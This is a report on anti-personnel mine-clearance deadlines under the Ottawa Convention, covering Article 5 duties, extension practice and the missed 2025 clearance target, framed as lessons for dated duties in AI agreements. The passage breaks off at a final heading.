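# Mine-clearance deadlines under the Ottawa Convention and what they suggest for dated duties in AI agreements

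## The Mine Ban Treaty and its ten-year clearance duty

The Mine Ban Treaty, also called the Ottawa Convention, is a 1997 agreement that bans anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them, touches them or comes near. States that join promise never to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep or transfer these mines. They must also clear any mines already in their territory. Negotiators adopted the text in Oslo on 18 September 1997, 122 countries signed it in Ottawa that December, and it entered into force on 1 March 1999. It now binds 162 states (its "states parties"), according to the treaty secretariat's *Statement from the Convention President on Lebanon's Accession to Mine Ban Convention* (2026). Another 35 states are not parties, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan, which never joined, and Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland,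 which withdrew. Poland was the last to leave, on 20 February 2026.

The big military powers' absence stems from how the treaty was negotiated. Earlier talks at the United Nations required every state to agree, and the heaviest users of mines would not. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, bypassed them by inviting governments to return to Ottawa in fourteen months and sign a finished ban (Global Rift, *The Ottawa Treaty at 29*, 2026). At the last round of talks, in Oslo, the United States tried to amend the draft's comprehensive ban, but the Arms Control Association reported that the pro-ban states overwhelmingly rejected the attempt. The states willing to accept a strict treaty therefore adopted one with no exceptions and no right to opt out of single clauses.

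### A prohibition and a duty with a date

Most of the treaty is a prohibition, which a government can obey in full from the first day, whatever its budget, by refraining from what is banned. Clearance is a positive obligation, meaning a duty to do something. A positive obligation with a fixed deadline is a dated duty. The treaty has two dated duties, which are to destroy stockpiles within four years and to clear mined land within ten. In an AI agreement, a ban on some kind of training run would be a prohibition, while a promise to have a national testing body operating by 2030 would be a dated duty.

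A state can keep a prohibition through good faith alone, but clearing a minefield also takes surveyors, deminers, machines, access to the land and years of steady funding. *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), the yearly survey by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, puts worldwide spending on work against mines at $1.07 billion in 2024. Three quarters of the international funding went to clearance programmes. A state can want to comply, start at once, and still have mines in the ground ten years later because the money ran out or fighting kept its teams away.

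Falling behind on clearance is also harder to detect than laying mines. Somebody may witness a mine being laid, but on any given day a state that is behind on clearance looks much like one that is on schedule.

### What Article 5 requires

The clearance duty is in Article 5, which sets three tasks. A state must make "every effort to identify all areas under its jurisdiction or control" where it knows or suspects there are anti-personnel mines. It must mark, monitor and fence those areas as soon as possible, so that civilians stay out until the mines are gone. It must also destroy all the mines in them "as soon as possible but not later than" ten years after the treaty takes effect for that state.

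Article 5 sets a stricter standard for destroying mines than for finding them. A state must make an effort to find minefields, and if it searches properly but overlooks one, it has still met that duty. The duty to destroy covers every mine, however remote the area or small the number. But a state can only destroy mines it has found, so meeting this duty depends on the search, which is held to a looser standard. This matters a good deal when a state declares that it has finished.

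A state must clear the minefields under its "jurisdiction or control", no matter who laid the mines. Jurisdiction is legal authority over a territory, control is actual possession of it, and either one is enough to create the duty. In the Falkland Islands, Argentine forces laid most of the mines during the 1982 war, but the United Kingdom had to remove them because it governs the islands. It declared the work complete on 14 November 2020. Argentina claims the same islands, so it also reported the minefields as its own and took on a deadline for land that its deminers could not enter. It was still asking for more time in 2025. Of the 13 states that the International Campaign to Ban Landmines listed as having asked by that October, only Argentina sent no multi-year work plan. Argentina's case is unusual, but the general problem is fairly common. A government that has lost part of its territory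 to an occupier or a rebel army is still required to clear the mines there, even though it no longer has the means to do so.

### How the ten years run

Each state's ten years start on the day the treaty enters into force for that state. For the first group of members, including Croatia, that day was 1 March 1999, so their deadline was 1 March 2009. The table of deadlines in the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Article 5* lists fourteen other states with the same deadline as Croatia. For a state that joins later, the treaty enters into force about half a year after the state deposits its papers, and the state then gets the full ten years. The treaty entered into force for Iraq on 1 February 2008, so Iraq's deadline was 1 February 2018, almost nine years after Croatia's.

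| State | Treaty binds it from | Ten years end | Declared complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria | 1 March 1999 | 1 March 2009 | 31 October 1999 |
| Malawi | 1 March 1999 | 1 March 2009 | 27 November 2008 |
| Croatia | 1 March 1999 | 1 March 2009 | March 2026 |
| Iraq | 1 February 2008 | 1 February 2018 | Not yet |
| Lebanon | 1 November 2026 | 1 November 2036 | Not yet |

Lebanon, the newest member, shows how easy it is to count the ten years from the wrong date. It deposited its papers on 1 May 2026, and the secretariat's country page, the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Lebanon*, gives 1 May 2036 as the clearance deadline. But Article 5 counts from entry into force, which the same page lists as 1 November 2026, so the deadline should be 1 November 2036. Libnanews' *Mines antipersonnel* (2026), reporting on the latest *Landmine Monitor*, also gives November 2036.

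Separate clocks are fair to late joiners. They also mean that the treaty itself sets no day by which all its members must have finished. (The 2025 date that members later adopted was a political aim and moved nobody's legal deadline.)

Bulgaria and Malawi both met the ten-year limit. Bulgaria took eight months, and Malawi finished about three months before the deadline. These dates don't show whether Malawi cleared its mines "as soon as possible", which depends on the money, teams and access it had each year. Suppose a state has a single minefield that one team could clear in two years, and the team starts work in year eight. The state meets the ten-year limit but breaks its promise to clear the mines as soon as possible, since it could have finished seven years earlier. A poor state with enormous minefields may work as fast as it can and still pass the limit with half the land dangerous.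 The treaty allows deadline extensions for such cases.

Each half of the rule covers a weakness in the other. A government bound only to clear its mines "as soon as possible" could plead difficulty indefinitely, while one bound only by the ten-year limit could do nothing for most of that time as mines continued to maim people. In practice, the ten-year limit is much easier to check, because anyone can compare it with a calendar. Checking whether a government acted as soon as possible takes detailed knowledge of what it could have done, and the government holds most of that knowledge.

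### Survey, clearance and the declaration

In practice under the treaty, completion means that a state declares it has met its Article 5 duty. Before doing so, it has to deal with every area on its list of suspected land. Under Article 2, land counts as a "mined area" even if mines are only suspected there. Taking land off the list is called land release, and there are three ways to do it.

The cheapest method is non-technical survey, in which surveyors read military records, study accident reports and talk to people who live nearby, without searching the ground. If farmers have ploughed a field for fifteen years without an explosion, the surveyors can stop treating it as suspected land. The next step is technical survey, in which teams enter the suspected land with detectors, dogs or machines and search parts of it to find where the mines begin and end. The last step is clearance, in which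 deminers search all of the remaining ground, by hand or with machines, and destroy every mine they find.

A hypothetical state has 100 square kilometres of suspected land and teams that can clear one square kilometre a year. Clearing all of it would take a century. But if non-technical survey cancels 70 square kilometres and technical survey releases another 22, deminers have only 8 left to clear, containing nearly all the mines. The surveys take two years and the clearance takes eight, so the state finishes just as its ten years end.

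States parties released 1,114.82 square kilometres of land in 2024, 80 per cent of it (roughly 890 square kilometres) through non-technical survey, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. Physical clearance is much slower. MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026), from the demining charity Mines Advisory Group, puts the world total for 2025 at 162.88 square kilometres cleared and 115,453 anti-personnel mines destroyed. Global Rift reports that Ukraine's national mine action platform listed about 132,076 square kilometres as possibly contaminated in February 2026, a figure that includes unexploded shells as well as mines. Clearing that much land at the 2025 global rate would take about 800 years, so only survey can substantially reduce the area within a lifetime.

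Survey releases less land where the estimate of the mined area is already precise. Lebanon had 15.79 square kilometres of recorded mined land, according to *Lebanon Clearing the Mines 2025* (2025) by Mine Action Review, a research project that tracks clearance country by country. In 2024 Lebanon released 0.51 square kilometres: 0.20 by clearance, 0.23 by technical survey and only 0.08 by non-technical survey. To finish in ten years, it would have to release nearly 1.6 square kilometres a year, three times its 2024 pace and twice its 2023 pace. Survey can also increase the known contamination, as it did in seven states parties during 2024, when surveyors identified previously unrecorded mined land.

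So the area released in a year is a poor measure of danger removed. A state that greatly overestimated its mined area at first can report a lot of progress from interviews alone. That progress is real for the farmers who get their fields back, but it is a poor guide to how fast the state can lift mines, which determines whether it meets its deadline.

When a state has no known mined areas left on its list, it declares completion to the other members. No standing inspectorate visits to confirm this. States parties report on their mined land every year, and *Landmine Monitor* compares these reports with other public information, but the International Campaign to Ban Landmines says its survey is not "a formal inspection regime". By late 2026, 32 states parties had declared completion, most recently Croatia, 17 years after its first deadline.

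### Mines found after completion

A declaration of completion covers the mined areas that a state knows about, and its search may have missed some. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention acknowledges that many states that declared completion have since discovered unknown mined areas or suffered new mine-laying. Article 5 has no clause for this, so the members adopted a rule in 2012. The *Extension Request process* of the Committee on Article 5 Implementation, a small group of states parties that studies requests for more time, lists this rule among the decisions that still guide the members' work. Under the rule, a state that finds a mined area after its deadline should tell the other members at once and destroy the mines as soon as possible. If it cannot finish before the members next meet, it should ask them for a new deadline, as short as possible and never longer than ten years. The clearance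 duty resumes, and the earlier declaration does not count as a breach.

Nigeria declared its mine clearance complete in 2011, but armed groups later laid improvised mines in the north-east. Improvised mines that victims set off count as anti-personnel mines under the treaty, so Nigeria again has an Article 5 deadline, which it asked to extend in 2025.

Algeria declared completion on 10 February 2017 and has since found mined areas it did not know about. Mine Action Review's *SRAAP Results of 2025 monitoring relating to survey and clearance* notes that Algeria is dealing with these areas but regards them as "residual", meaning leftovers that may turn up for decades after any war, and that it has no current deadline. If Algeria destroys each find before the next meeting of the members, the 2012 rule requires nothing more. If the work takes longer, the "residual" label is hard to defend, because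 Article 5 covers all anti-personnel mines in mined areas, with no exception for the last few.

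## How clearance deadlines are extended, and when a missed date is a breach

A state that cannot clear its mined land within ten years can ask the other members for more time. If they agree, the new date replaces the old one, and missing the old date is not a breach. The state breaches its Article 5 deadline if the date arrives with known mines still in the ground and no extension. Even with an extension, the state must still clear its land "as soon as possible", so it cannot pause the work.

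### What the treaty says about extensions

Paragraphs 3 to 6 of Article 5 set the rules for extensions. A state that expects to miss its deadline may request an extension of up to ten years. It applies to a Meeting of the States Parties, the members' regular meeting, or to the Review Conference that replaces it about every five years. The request must give the length of the extension and the reasons for it, including the progress of the work, the state's available money and equipment, and the obstacles it faces. It must also describe the humanitarian, social, economic and environmental effects of the delay. The members then decide by a majority of those present and voting.

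A state may apply again when an extension runs out, provided it reports what it did during the last one. Each extension can last up to ten years, and a state can have any number of them. The members must consider the facts in a request, but the treaty sets no test for granting it. It doesn't specify how hard a state must have tried or which excuses are acceptable.

### From application to decision

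The members agreed on a procedure for handling requests in 2006, a little over two years before the first deadlines fell. A state should file by 31 March of the year in which it wants a decision. The Article 5 Committee, which had four member states in 2025, then has until mid-September to analyse the request. It questions the state and consults demining organisations, and the state presents its case informally at a meeting in June. The state can revise or add to its request before the members decide at the end of the year.

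Some requests arrive without a detailed work plan, and the Committee on Article 5 Implementation has to ask for one before it can start. The Committee says this often happens when a government has not used the templates and drafting help on offer.

Since 2012 the members have also advised a two-step application for states that do not know how much of their land is mined. These states should first request only the time they need to survey the land, then apply again once they can write a realistic plan. Burkina Faso and Nigeria did this in 2025, and both received deadlines of 31 December 2028. Both will probably need another extension, which under this advice would not be a sign of failure.

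Angola's latest request shows what the members ask for in return for more time. Angola's first deadline was 1 January 2013. In 2017 it promised to finish by an extended deadline of 31 December 2025, but it did not. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Final report* (2025), the record of the members' December 2025 meeting, notes the broken commitment but also Angola's "commendable progress", including a clearer picture of the land still to be cleared. The members unanimously extended the deadline to 31 December 2030, which gave Angola the five years it said it needed.

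They also asked Angola for an updated work plan by 30 April 2028. The plan should list every area known or suspected to contain mines, show how much land each organisation will deal with each year, and match the work to a budget. Angola should also report every April on eleven subjects, including the land released by each method and the money received.

None of this is a condition of the extension. The decision says only that the treaty "would benefit from" Angola sending the plan and the reports. If Angola sends nothing in 2028, it still has until the end of 2030. The other members could raise this when Angola next applied for an extension, but the decision gives them no way to shorten the current one.

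### How many states have needed more time

The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's table of clearance deadlines lists 63 states that have reported mined land. Its dates show that 40 of them had received at least one extension, and that 10 of those 40 had finished clearance. Two later events change the count. Croatia declared completion in March 2026, and Burkina Faso, which the table omits, received a new deadline in December 2025.

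| Outcome | States |
|---|---|
| Finished by the first deadline | 18 |
| Finished after the first deadline, with no extension listed | 3 |
| Received an extension and finished | 11 |
| Received an extension and not yet finished | 30 |
| First deadline still to come | 2 |

Of the 62 states whose first deadline has passed, 41 have had an extension, and only 11 of those 41 have finished clearing their mines.

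The three states that finished late without an extension are Germany, Hungary and Oman. Oman was one day late and Hungary almost five years. Finishing late is not necessarily a breach, because the members' 2012 rule covers minefields found after a deadline. Mozambique, Nicaragua and Uganda received extensions, but the table lists completion dates four to nine months after the extended deadlines.

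Cambodia's original deadline was 1 January 2010, and it has been extended three times. The Star's *Cambodian mine clearance target extended to 2030 amid ongoing border challenges* (2025) recounts that the first extension moved it to the end of 2019 and the second to the end of 2025. The third runs to 31 December 2030. If Cambodia uses all of that time, it will have taken 31 years to fulfil a duty with a ten-year limit, without ever missing a deadline that was in force. When the members granted the third extension, Cambodia had suspended its survey operations, and its plan depended on cooperation with Thailand, despite a dispute between the two countries. The members asked Cambodia to submit updated plans in 2027 and 2029.

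There is no sign that the members have ever refused an extension request. They granted all 14 they considered in December 2025. The Committee's 2023 review of the procedure lists problems such as missing work plans and late filing, but mentions no refusals.

Votes also seem to matter little. Twelve of the 14 decisions record that the members agreed "unanimously". The word does not appear in the decisions on Argentina and Cambodia, although The Star reported unanimous backing for Cambodia. Both countries were in dispute with another member. The United Kingdom disputes Argentina's claim to the Falkland Islands, and mines had injured Thai soldiers in incidents that the treaty's compliance committee had taken up with Thailand and Cambodia. Thailand chaired the Article 5 Committee that year, but the United Kingdom presented the analysis of Cambodia's request.

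The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Programme* (2026) for the June talks lists requests from nine more states for the 2026 meeting: Bosnia and Herzegovina, Mali, Mauritania, Senegal, Serbia, Somalia, Sudan, Tajikistan and Thailand. That meeting is scheduled for 30 November to 4 December 2026, according to the Convention's *Twenty-Third Meeting of the States Parties*, so the count above does not include its decisions.

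### Late requests and lapsed deadlines

Senegal nearly breached the Convention because it requested an extension late. Its original deadline was 1 March 2009, and the members had unanimously granted it three extensions, according to a paper on its latest request published by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA, 2025). The third was due to end on 1 March 2026. Senegal should have applied for a fourth by 31 March 2025, but its request arrived on 3 November, four weeks before the meeting, and the Committee had no time to analyse it.

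The members extended Senegal's deadline by one year, to 1 March 2027, and told it to file a full request by 31 March 2026. If they had instead put off the decision for a year, Senegal would have been in breach for about nine months. Tajikistan, which had applied on 16 October, also received one year. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's paper on Tajikistan's request shows that the Committee had proposed the one-year extension so that the full procedure could take place.

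Senegal submitted a proper application after the short extension. Mine Action Review reports that a new director took over the national mine action centre in February 2026, brought its staff back to work and submitted the revised request. The change of director may explain the application better than the members' decision does. Still, a one-year extension brought Senegal back to the members sooner than a five-year extension would have.

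Argentina says it needs an extension because it "does not exercise territorial control over the land to be demined", meaning the Falkland Islands, a problem that more time or money cannot solve. The United Kingdom, which has declared the islands clear, replies that no duty to clear them can exist. The convention's members extended Argentina's deadline to 1 March 2029 without ruling on either claim. They asked Argentina to keep looking for a cooperative solution and to report any change in who controls the land.

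This extension keeps Argentina out of breach and lets the members avoid a sovereignty dispute they have no power to settle, but it has nothing to do with clearance work.

A state that does not ask for more time is in breach from the day its deadline passes. Ukraine missed its first deadline, 1 June 2016, without requesting an extension, and had no valid deadline until the treaty's members granted one in late 2018. They have since extended it to 1 December 2033. The treaty imposed no penalty for the gap, and Ukraine remedied it by submitting the request it should have made before 2016.

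Eritrea's position is less certain. Its deadline in the table is 31 December 2024, and it did not apply for an extension in 2025 or 2026. Unless the Review Conference of November 2024 gave it more time, Eritrea has been in breach since the start of 2025.

### Suspension and withdrawal

In July 2025 Ukraine told the United Nations that it had decided "to suspend the operation" of the treaty. Global Rift reports that Ukraine meant the suspension to last for the duration of the war. Suspending the treaty would lift even the ban on using mines, whereas an extension changes the date of one duty and leaves the rest of the treaty in place.

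Ukraine could not leave the convention during a war. Under Article 20, a withdrawal normally takes effect after six months, but if the state is engaged in an armed conflict when the six months end, it remains bound until the conflict is over.

Several members, including Austria, Belgium, Norway and Switzerland, objected to Ukraine's suspension of the treaty. At the December meeting, the demining organisation Norwegian People's Aid (NPA, 2025) argued that the suspension was unlawful because Article 1 forbids the use of mines "under any circumstances" and Article 19 prevents states from opting out of any part of the treaty. The members agreed, and their final report affirms that the treaty does not allow suspension, so Ukraine remains bound by all of it, including its 2033 clearance deadline. NPA's *States Parties Affirm* called the decision necessary to preserve the treaty's integrity.

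The members' only further action was to invite Ukraine to a "cooperative dialogue". At the same meeting they welcomed an updated clearance plan from Ukraine, though Ukraine is not on the list of participants. Ukraine evidently still intended to clear its land, whatever its position on the ban.

Withdrawal, by contrast, is lawful. The five states that have left gave notice between June and August 2025. They cited military threats from Russia, according to The Nation's *Global Landmine Casualties Reach Four-Year High Amid Conflict Surge*. None of the five reported mined land, so none had a clearance deadline to escape. Their departure weakens the ban on mines but is not evidence that states leave because the clearance duty is too hard.

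### The stockpile deadline has no extensions

Article 4 contains the treaty's other dated duty, to destroy stockpiles within four years, and has no extension clause. A state that misses this deadline is in breach until it finishes destroying its stockpile, however good its reasons for the delay.

Greece and Ukraine are in that position. The treaty has bound Greece since 1 March 2004, so its four-year deadline was 1 March 2008. Ukraine's was 1 June 2010. The 2025 final report describes both as being in "non-compliance" with Article 4. It does not use that term for any of the 14 states that asked for more time to clear land.

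In practice, the members treat the two kinds of delay similarly. They asked Greece and Ukraine for dated plans and regular progress reports, much as they asked Angola. Greece gave the meeting a timetable for finishing. Anadolu (2025) reported that over 81,000 mines had been destroyed in five months and more than 260,000 transferred to Croatia for disposal, apparently by Greece. This is real progress, though it came some 17 years after Greece's deadline.

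Far more states have kept the stockpile duty than the clearance duty. Global Rift, citing the 2026 edition of *Landmine Monitor*, reports that 94 countries have destroyed their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all. The stockpile duty has no extension clause, but it would be easier to keep even with one. Stored mines sit in warehouses that the army controls, where soldiers can count them, while minefields may lie undiscovered or behind a front line. The two records therefore cannot show whether a stricter clearance deadline would have produced faster work.

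### The dispute over leniency

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) thinks the convention's members grant extensions too readily. Its page *Clear mines* says that extensions were meant for exceptional cases, such as continuing conflict or very heavy contamination, but that "an alarmingly large number" of states have received them. It argues that several of these states would probably not have needed more time if they had started earlier or worked more efficiently.

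The decisions of December 2025 give this complaint some support. In seven of the 14 decisions, the members recorded that the state had not kept its main commitment, to finish by its existing deadline, and then gave it a new one. Colombia told them that it did not expect to meet its new deadline either, because armed groups were still laying mines and its teams could not reach some areas. The members still called its plan "workable" and gave it until 31 December 2030. These decisions give governments little reason to fear that a request will be refused.

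But if the members had refused, Colombia would have had the same minefields and armed groups in January 2026, and it would also have been in breach. The treaty gives members no fine or other penalty to impose. Refusing Colombia after an honest forecast might also have led the next applicant to promise a date it did not believe in. Leniency is more likely to do harm during the first ten years, if a government puts off surveying its land because it expects an extension. ICBL's criticism is strongest on this point, though it is hard to prove for any one country, since war or lack of money may also cause a slow start.

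The Committee on Article 5 Implementation defended the procedure in its 2023 review. It wrote that the procedure is meant to support states with clearance, and that any change should avoid "an adversarial approach" and undue pressure on them. It also opposed adding another layer of scrutiny. The affected states it consulted saw no need to change the procedure and said their main difficulty was a lack of resources.

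That evidence comes largely from states that receive extensions, and they are unlikely to complain that extensions are too easy to get. Two of the Committee's four members at the time, Colombia and Iraq, were working under extended deadlines. They know the work better than most, and their account of the funding problem may still be accurate, but their approval of the procedure deserves less weight.

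ICBL and the members disagree less than the campaigners' language suggests. ICBL wants applicants to request only the years they strictly need, and it wants the members to state any concerns and set milestones in their decisions. It also wants states that fall well behind to have to submit a new plan. It does not ask the members to refuse requests. The members already do much of what ICBL wants, as in Angola's case, but they rarely give a state less time than it has asked for, and they attach no consequence to a missing plan.

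## The 2025 clearance target and why it was missed

In June 2014 the members of the Mine Ban Treaty met in Maputo, Mozambique, and set a common target date for finishing their work. In their declaration of 27 June, they expressed the hope that by 2025 they would have met their clearance duties "to the fullest extent possible". *The Ottawa Treaty's 2025 goal for clearance* (Loughran and Wallen 2018), a policy brief for the demining charities MAG and the HALO Trust, quotes this wording. The target applied to all the treaty's dated duties, above all clearance.

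### A shared date without legal force

The 2025 target was a shared political aim that left each state's legal deadline unchanged, so a state could miss it without being in breach. States aspired to meet it "to the fullest extent possible", which let each government judge what was possible. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Completion in 2025?* calls 2025 an "aspirational goal".

The target looked undemanding. Loughran and Wallen point out that every clearance deadline and plan in force in 2014 ended before 2025. If each state had kept its existing deadline, they would all have finished early. In effect, the members were promising that they would soon stop needing extensions.

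They went on granting them. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines lists 32 states parties with clearance still to do in October 2025, and 22 of them had deadlines later than 2025. Only two of the 22, Palestine and Sri Lanka, were still in their first ten years. In November 2024, with thirteen months to go, the Review Conference moved the deadlines of Afghanistan, Chad, Cyprus, Eritrea and Niger to dates between 2027 and 2030. (Eritrea therefore has until 31 December 2027 and is not in breach, although the convention's own table still shows its old deadline.)

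The other ten states all had a legal deadline of 31 December 2025, and some had needed extensions of odd lengths to reach it, such as three years and ten months for Türkiye and five years and nine months for Tajikistan. These governments probably chose the date to match the Maputo target. All ten asked for more time in 2025.

### What HALO and MAG said it would take

In 2018 Loughran and Wallen thought that most affected states could still finish clearance before 2025 with the right support. They estimated that this would take at least $100 million more a year in international aid, on top of whatever new emergencies required. Angola, Cambodia, Sri Lanka and Zimbabwe alone needed another $54 million a year, which would have raised their combined funding to 2.4 times its level at the time. States also had to use better survey methods, so that deminers searched only where there was evidence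 of mines, but many did not do this.

HALO and MAG are paid to clear mines and were campaigning for this money, so they had reason to present the goal as affordable and close. But readers can check their estimate against what donors later gave.

### The result

Five states declared completion between the Maputo meeting and the end of 2025: Mozambique in 2015, Algeria in 2017, Chile and the United Kingdom in 2020, and Oman in 2025. Croatia followed in early 2026. A news item accompanying ReliefWeb's *Clearing the Mines 2025 report reveals worst ever violations* (2025) dates the Croatian government's announcement to 27 February, two days before the country's extended deadline.

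Croatia's departure and Burkina Faso's new deadline leave 32 states parties with mines to clear. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) notes that 26 of the 32 on its own list had been clearing mines for 20 years or more. That edition counted 57 contaminated states and areas, including those outside the treaty. The 2026 edition counts at least 65, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026). The newer count includes places where contamination is only suspected, so the increase does not show that mines spread to eight more places in a year.

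Clearance has slowed. MAG's *2025 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2025) gives a world total of 175 square kilometres physically cleared in 2024, down 26 per cent from the year before. The total for 2025 was 163. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which counts only convention members with clearance still to do, reports a sharper fall, from about 281 square kilometres in 2023 to 168 in 2024. The two organisations' figures for 2023 differ, but both show a decline. Landmine Monitor found no satisfactory explanation for the drop.

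Total land released rose in 2024, which can hide this. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025) counts all of that land as "cleared", although most of it was released through survey alone.

MAG reports that Cambodia, Croatia and Iraq accounted for 81 per cent of the world's clearance in 2025. Croatia has no known minefields left, so the world total will probably fall again in 2026 unless other countries speed up.

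### Why states fell behind

Many governments did not know how much mined land they had when they set their dates, so they could not plan realistically. In Angola, a new survey cancelled about 90 per cent of the land it re-examined because earlier surveyors had listed it in error. Ethiopia removed nearly 600 square kilometres from its database in 2024, more than half of all the land that members released that year, while its clearance and technical survey together covered 0.44 square kilometres. Somalia's official report for 2024 lists 122.9 square kilometres of land with anti-personnel mines, but the United Nations mine action service told the International Campaign to Ban Landmines that the figure was 0.91 square kilometres, plus 4.5 square kilometres of mixed contamination.

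Estimates of mined land can also be too low. Cambodia planned to release 168 square kilometres in 2024 but released only 100, partly because surveyors kept finding minefields that were not on its list. Clearance can also slow after an estimate improves. Angola's re-survey made 2025 look achievable, but its land release fell by almost half in 2024, to 5.55 square kilometres, as its teams reached more complex minefields and funding shrank.

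Money was the obstacle HALO and MAG had warned about most. Mine action funding was $479.5 million in 2016, and international donors alone gave $761 million in 2024. Of the 2024 money, $252.4 million went to Ukraine, a new emergency of the kind the two charities had left out of their estimate. The rest of the world received about $509 million, only about $30 million more than the 2016 figure before adjusting for inflation. Most of the extra $100 million a year never reached the countries that needed it to finish clearance.

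The funding also depends on a few governments. Five donors supplied 62 per cent of it in 2024, according to Landmine Monitor. Human Rights Watch reports that the largest, the United States, gave over a third less in 2024 than in 2023. The United States then froze foreign aid in 2025, and The Nation reports that the American cuts ended programmes in six countries. The freeze explains little of the missed target, because most of the 32 states were already far behind when it came, but it will matter more for later deadlines.

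Countries with few mines can be the worst funded. Of the 12 states parties with less than five square kilometres left to clear, five received no international money for clearance in 2024. Mauritania, which has over 20 square kilometres left, ran out of money and had to stop work partway through a minefield. In 2025 a working group chaired by Norway began studying a voluntary trust fund for states in this position.

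New mines undid some of the progress. At the end of 2014, a few months after the Maputo meeting, Iraqi forces began retaking land from the Islamic State group. Demining organisations found improvised mines there on a scale that Loughran and Wallen say nobody had seen since the early 1990s. Burkina Faso told the other states parties in 2008 that it had no mined areas. Its security forces later began jamming the radio signals that armed groups used to set off bombs, and from 2018 the groups turned to pressure plates, which need no signal. Improvised mines and other homemade bombs have since caused more than 1,600 casualties in the country. At least 25 states parties now have, or probably have, improvised mines.

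Fighting keeps deminers away from land they already know about. Sudan released none of its recorded mined land in 2024. Its teams worked in Khartoum, where they found 7,793 unexploded shells and bombs but no mines. Its plan still calls for releasing more than eight square kilometres of mined land a year until April 2027. In Colombia, deminers are working in 84 municipalities, but not yet in another 102 where mines are suspected. Cyprus has had five three-year extensions for minefields in the Turkish-controlled north and the buffer zone, where its government cannot send deminers.

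**Low priority at home** is harder to prove, since governments rarely admit to it. Ecuador had about one hectare of mined land left in September 2025 and asked for two more years, its fifth extension. It said it had moved money to security and disaster relief. The government chose to put these ahead of clearance, perhaps rightly, since it was facing an internal armed conflict. Bosnia and Herzegovina, whose land release halved in 2024, blames a lack of suitable legislation as well as a lack of money and staff. Its mine action centre has drawn up scenarios that end in 2031, 2036 or 2043.

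A government can control its own laws, budget priorities and survey methods. It has little control over foreign aid budgets and often none over armed groups or occupied land. It cannot control how much it knows at first about the extent of contamination, but it can learn more over time. Ethiopia had been a party to the treaty for 19 years when it cleaned up its database, though war accounts for part of that delay.

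No one can say precisely how much of the shortfall each of the two kinds of cause explains, because most of the evidence comes from the states' own extension requests, and states have a strong incentive to stress obstacles outside their control. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines notes that states cite the same difficulties year after year, and wants them to explain the decline in clearance in more depth.

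### Whether the dates sped up clearance

The Maputo target did not produce a lasting rise in output. Around the time of the meeting, deminers were clearing over 200 square kilometres a year and destroying more than 240,000 mines, according to Loughran and Wallen. In 2025 they cleared 163 square kilometres and destroyed 115,453 mines. Better surveys could explain the smaller area, because teams would spend less time clearing ground that held no mines, but then the number of mines destroyed should have stayed about the same, and it fell by more than half. Output might have fallen further without the target.

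Cambodia offers the best evidence that a date can help. Its legal deadline and the Maputo target both fell in 2025, and the government raised extra money to expand its demining teams in time. In 2023 it released 328 square kilometres, nearly half the total for all members, and destroyed 23,946 mines. It could not keep up that pace in 2024. After deciding to seek an extension, it planned 130 square kilometres for 2026 and 78.5 a year after that. The approaching deadline seems to have attracted money and effort, and the prospect of a later one seems to have let the pace drop. But the remaining land may be slower to clear, which could also explain the drop.

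States also tend to declare completion close to a deadline. Malawi and Oman did so near their first deadlines, and Croatia near its extended one. Five states declared completion in 2009, the year the first deadlines fell, the same number as in the eleven and a half years from the Maputo conference to the end of 2025. But the states that finished early in the treaty's life generally had less to clear, and a deadline can lead a state to declare completion sooner without speeding up the clearance.

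Croatia does not appear to have sped up clearance to meet its last deadline. It released 51.7 square kilometres in 2024 and had 59.4 left at the start of 2025. Clearing that by the end of February 2026 meant working at about 51 square kilometres a year, almost exactly the previous pace. Croatia met the deadline because it had chosen a date that fitted its capacity and kept its teams working steadily. The date may also have helped it protect the budget.

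States that still have mines have also had deadlines, in some cases five or six. Chad has had its deadline extended five times, and it released no land in 2024. A deadline evidently does little to speed clearance where there is no money or no access to the mined land.

States parties clear more than states outside the treaty, but the deadlines may not be the reason. In 2025, 95 per cent of all clearance took place in states parties, although 22 of the contaminated states are not members. States that wanted to keep their minefields, such as South Korea, did not join, and other non-members, such as Myanmar and Syria, have been at war. Membership also brings the ban on new mines, a right to seek help and the deadline together, so the comparison cannot separate the deadline's effect from that of the other two.

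Places that could not join the convention are more informative. Taiwan finished clearing its mines by the end of 2014 without a treaty deadline. Kosovo, which also has no deadline, had 0.58 square kilometres of mined land left at the end of 2023, plus some land that contained both mines and cluster bomblets. Two small territories are limited evidence, but they show that a willing government can finish or nearly finish clearance without a legal deadline.

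### Progress that the count of finished states hides

Counting only finished states puts a country with one hectare left to clear in the same category as a country with a thousand square kilometres left. The five states below were all unfinished by that count at the end of 2025. The areas come from the International Campaign to Ban Landmines and are mostly for the end of 2024. The last column is the land left divided by the land released that year.

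| State | Mined land left (km²) | Released in 2024 (km²) | Years to finish at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatia | 59.44 | 51.72 | 1.1 |
| Colombia | 3.06 | 1.47 | 2.1 |
| Zimbabwe | 12 | 4.39 | 2.7 |
| Mauritania | Over 20 | 0.06 | Over 300 |
| Niger | 0.18 | 0 | Never |

Zimbabwe destroyed 31,672 mines in 2024, more than any other country, while Niger released no land. A count of finished states treats them the same because neither has finished. Projected completion dates are rough, since surveyors may find more mined land, as they probably will in Colombia, but they still distinguish the states that are nearly done from those that have stalled.

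The count can also mislead in the other direction. Guinea-Bissau and Mauritania, like Nigeria, declared completion and later reported mined areas again. A fairer measure would combine the remaining confirmed mined area and the number of mines destroyed each year. Neither figure is enough alone, because a government can shrink its suspected area by correcting a database, and clearing a single dense minefield can sharply raise one year's count of destroyed mines.

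### The next date

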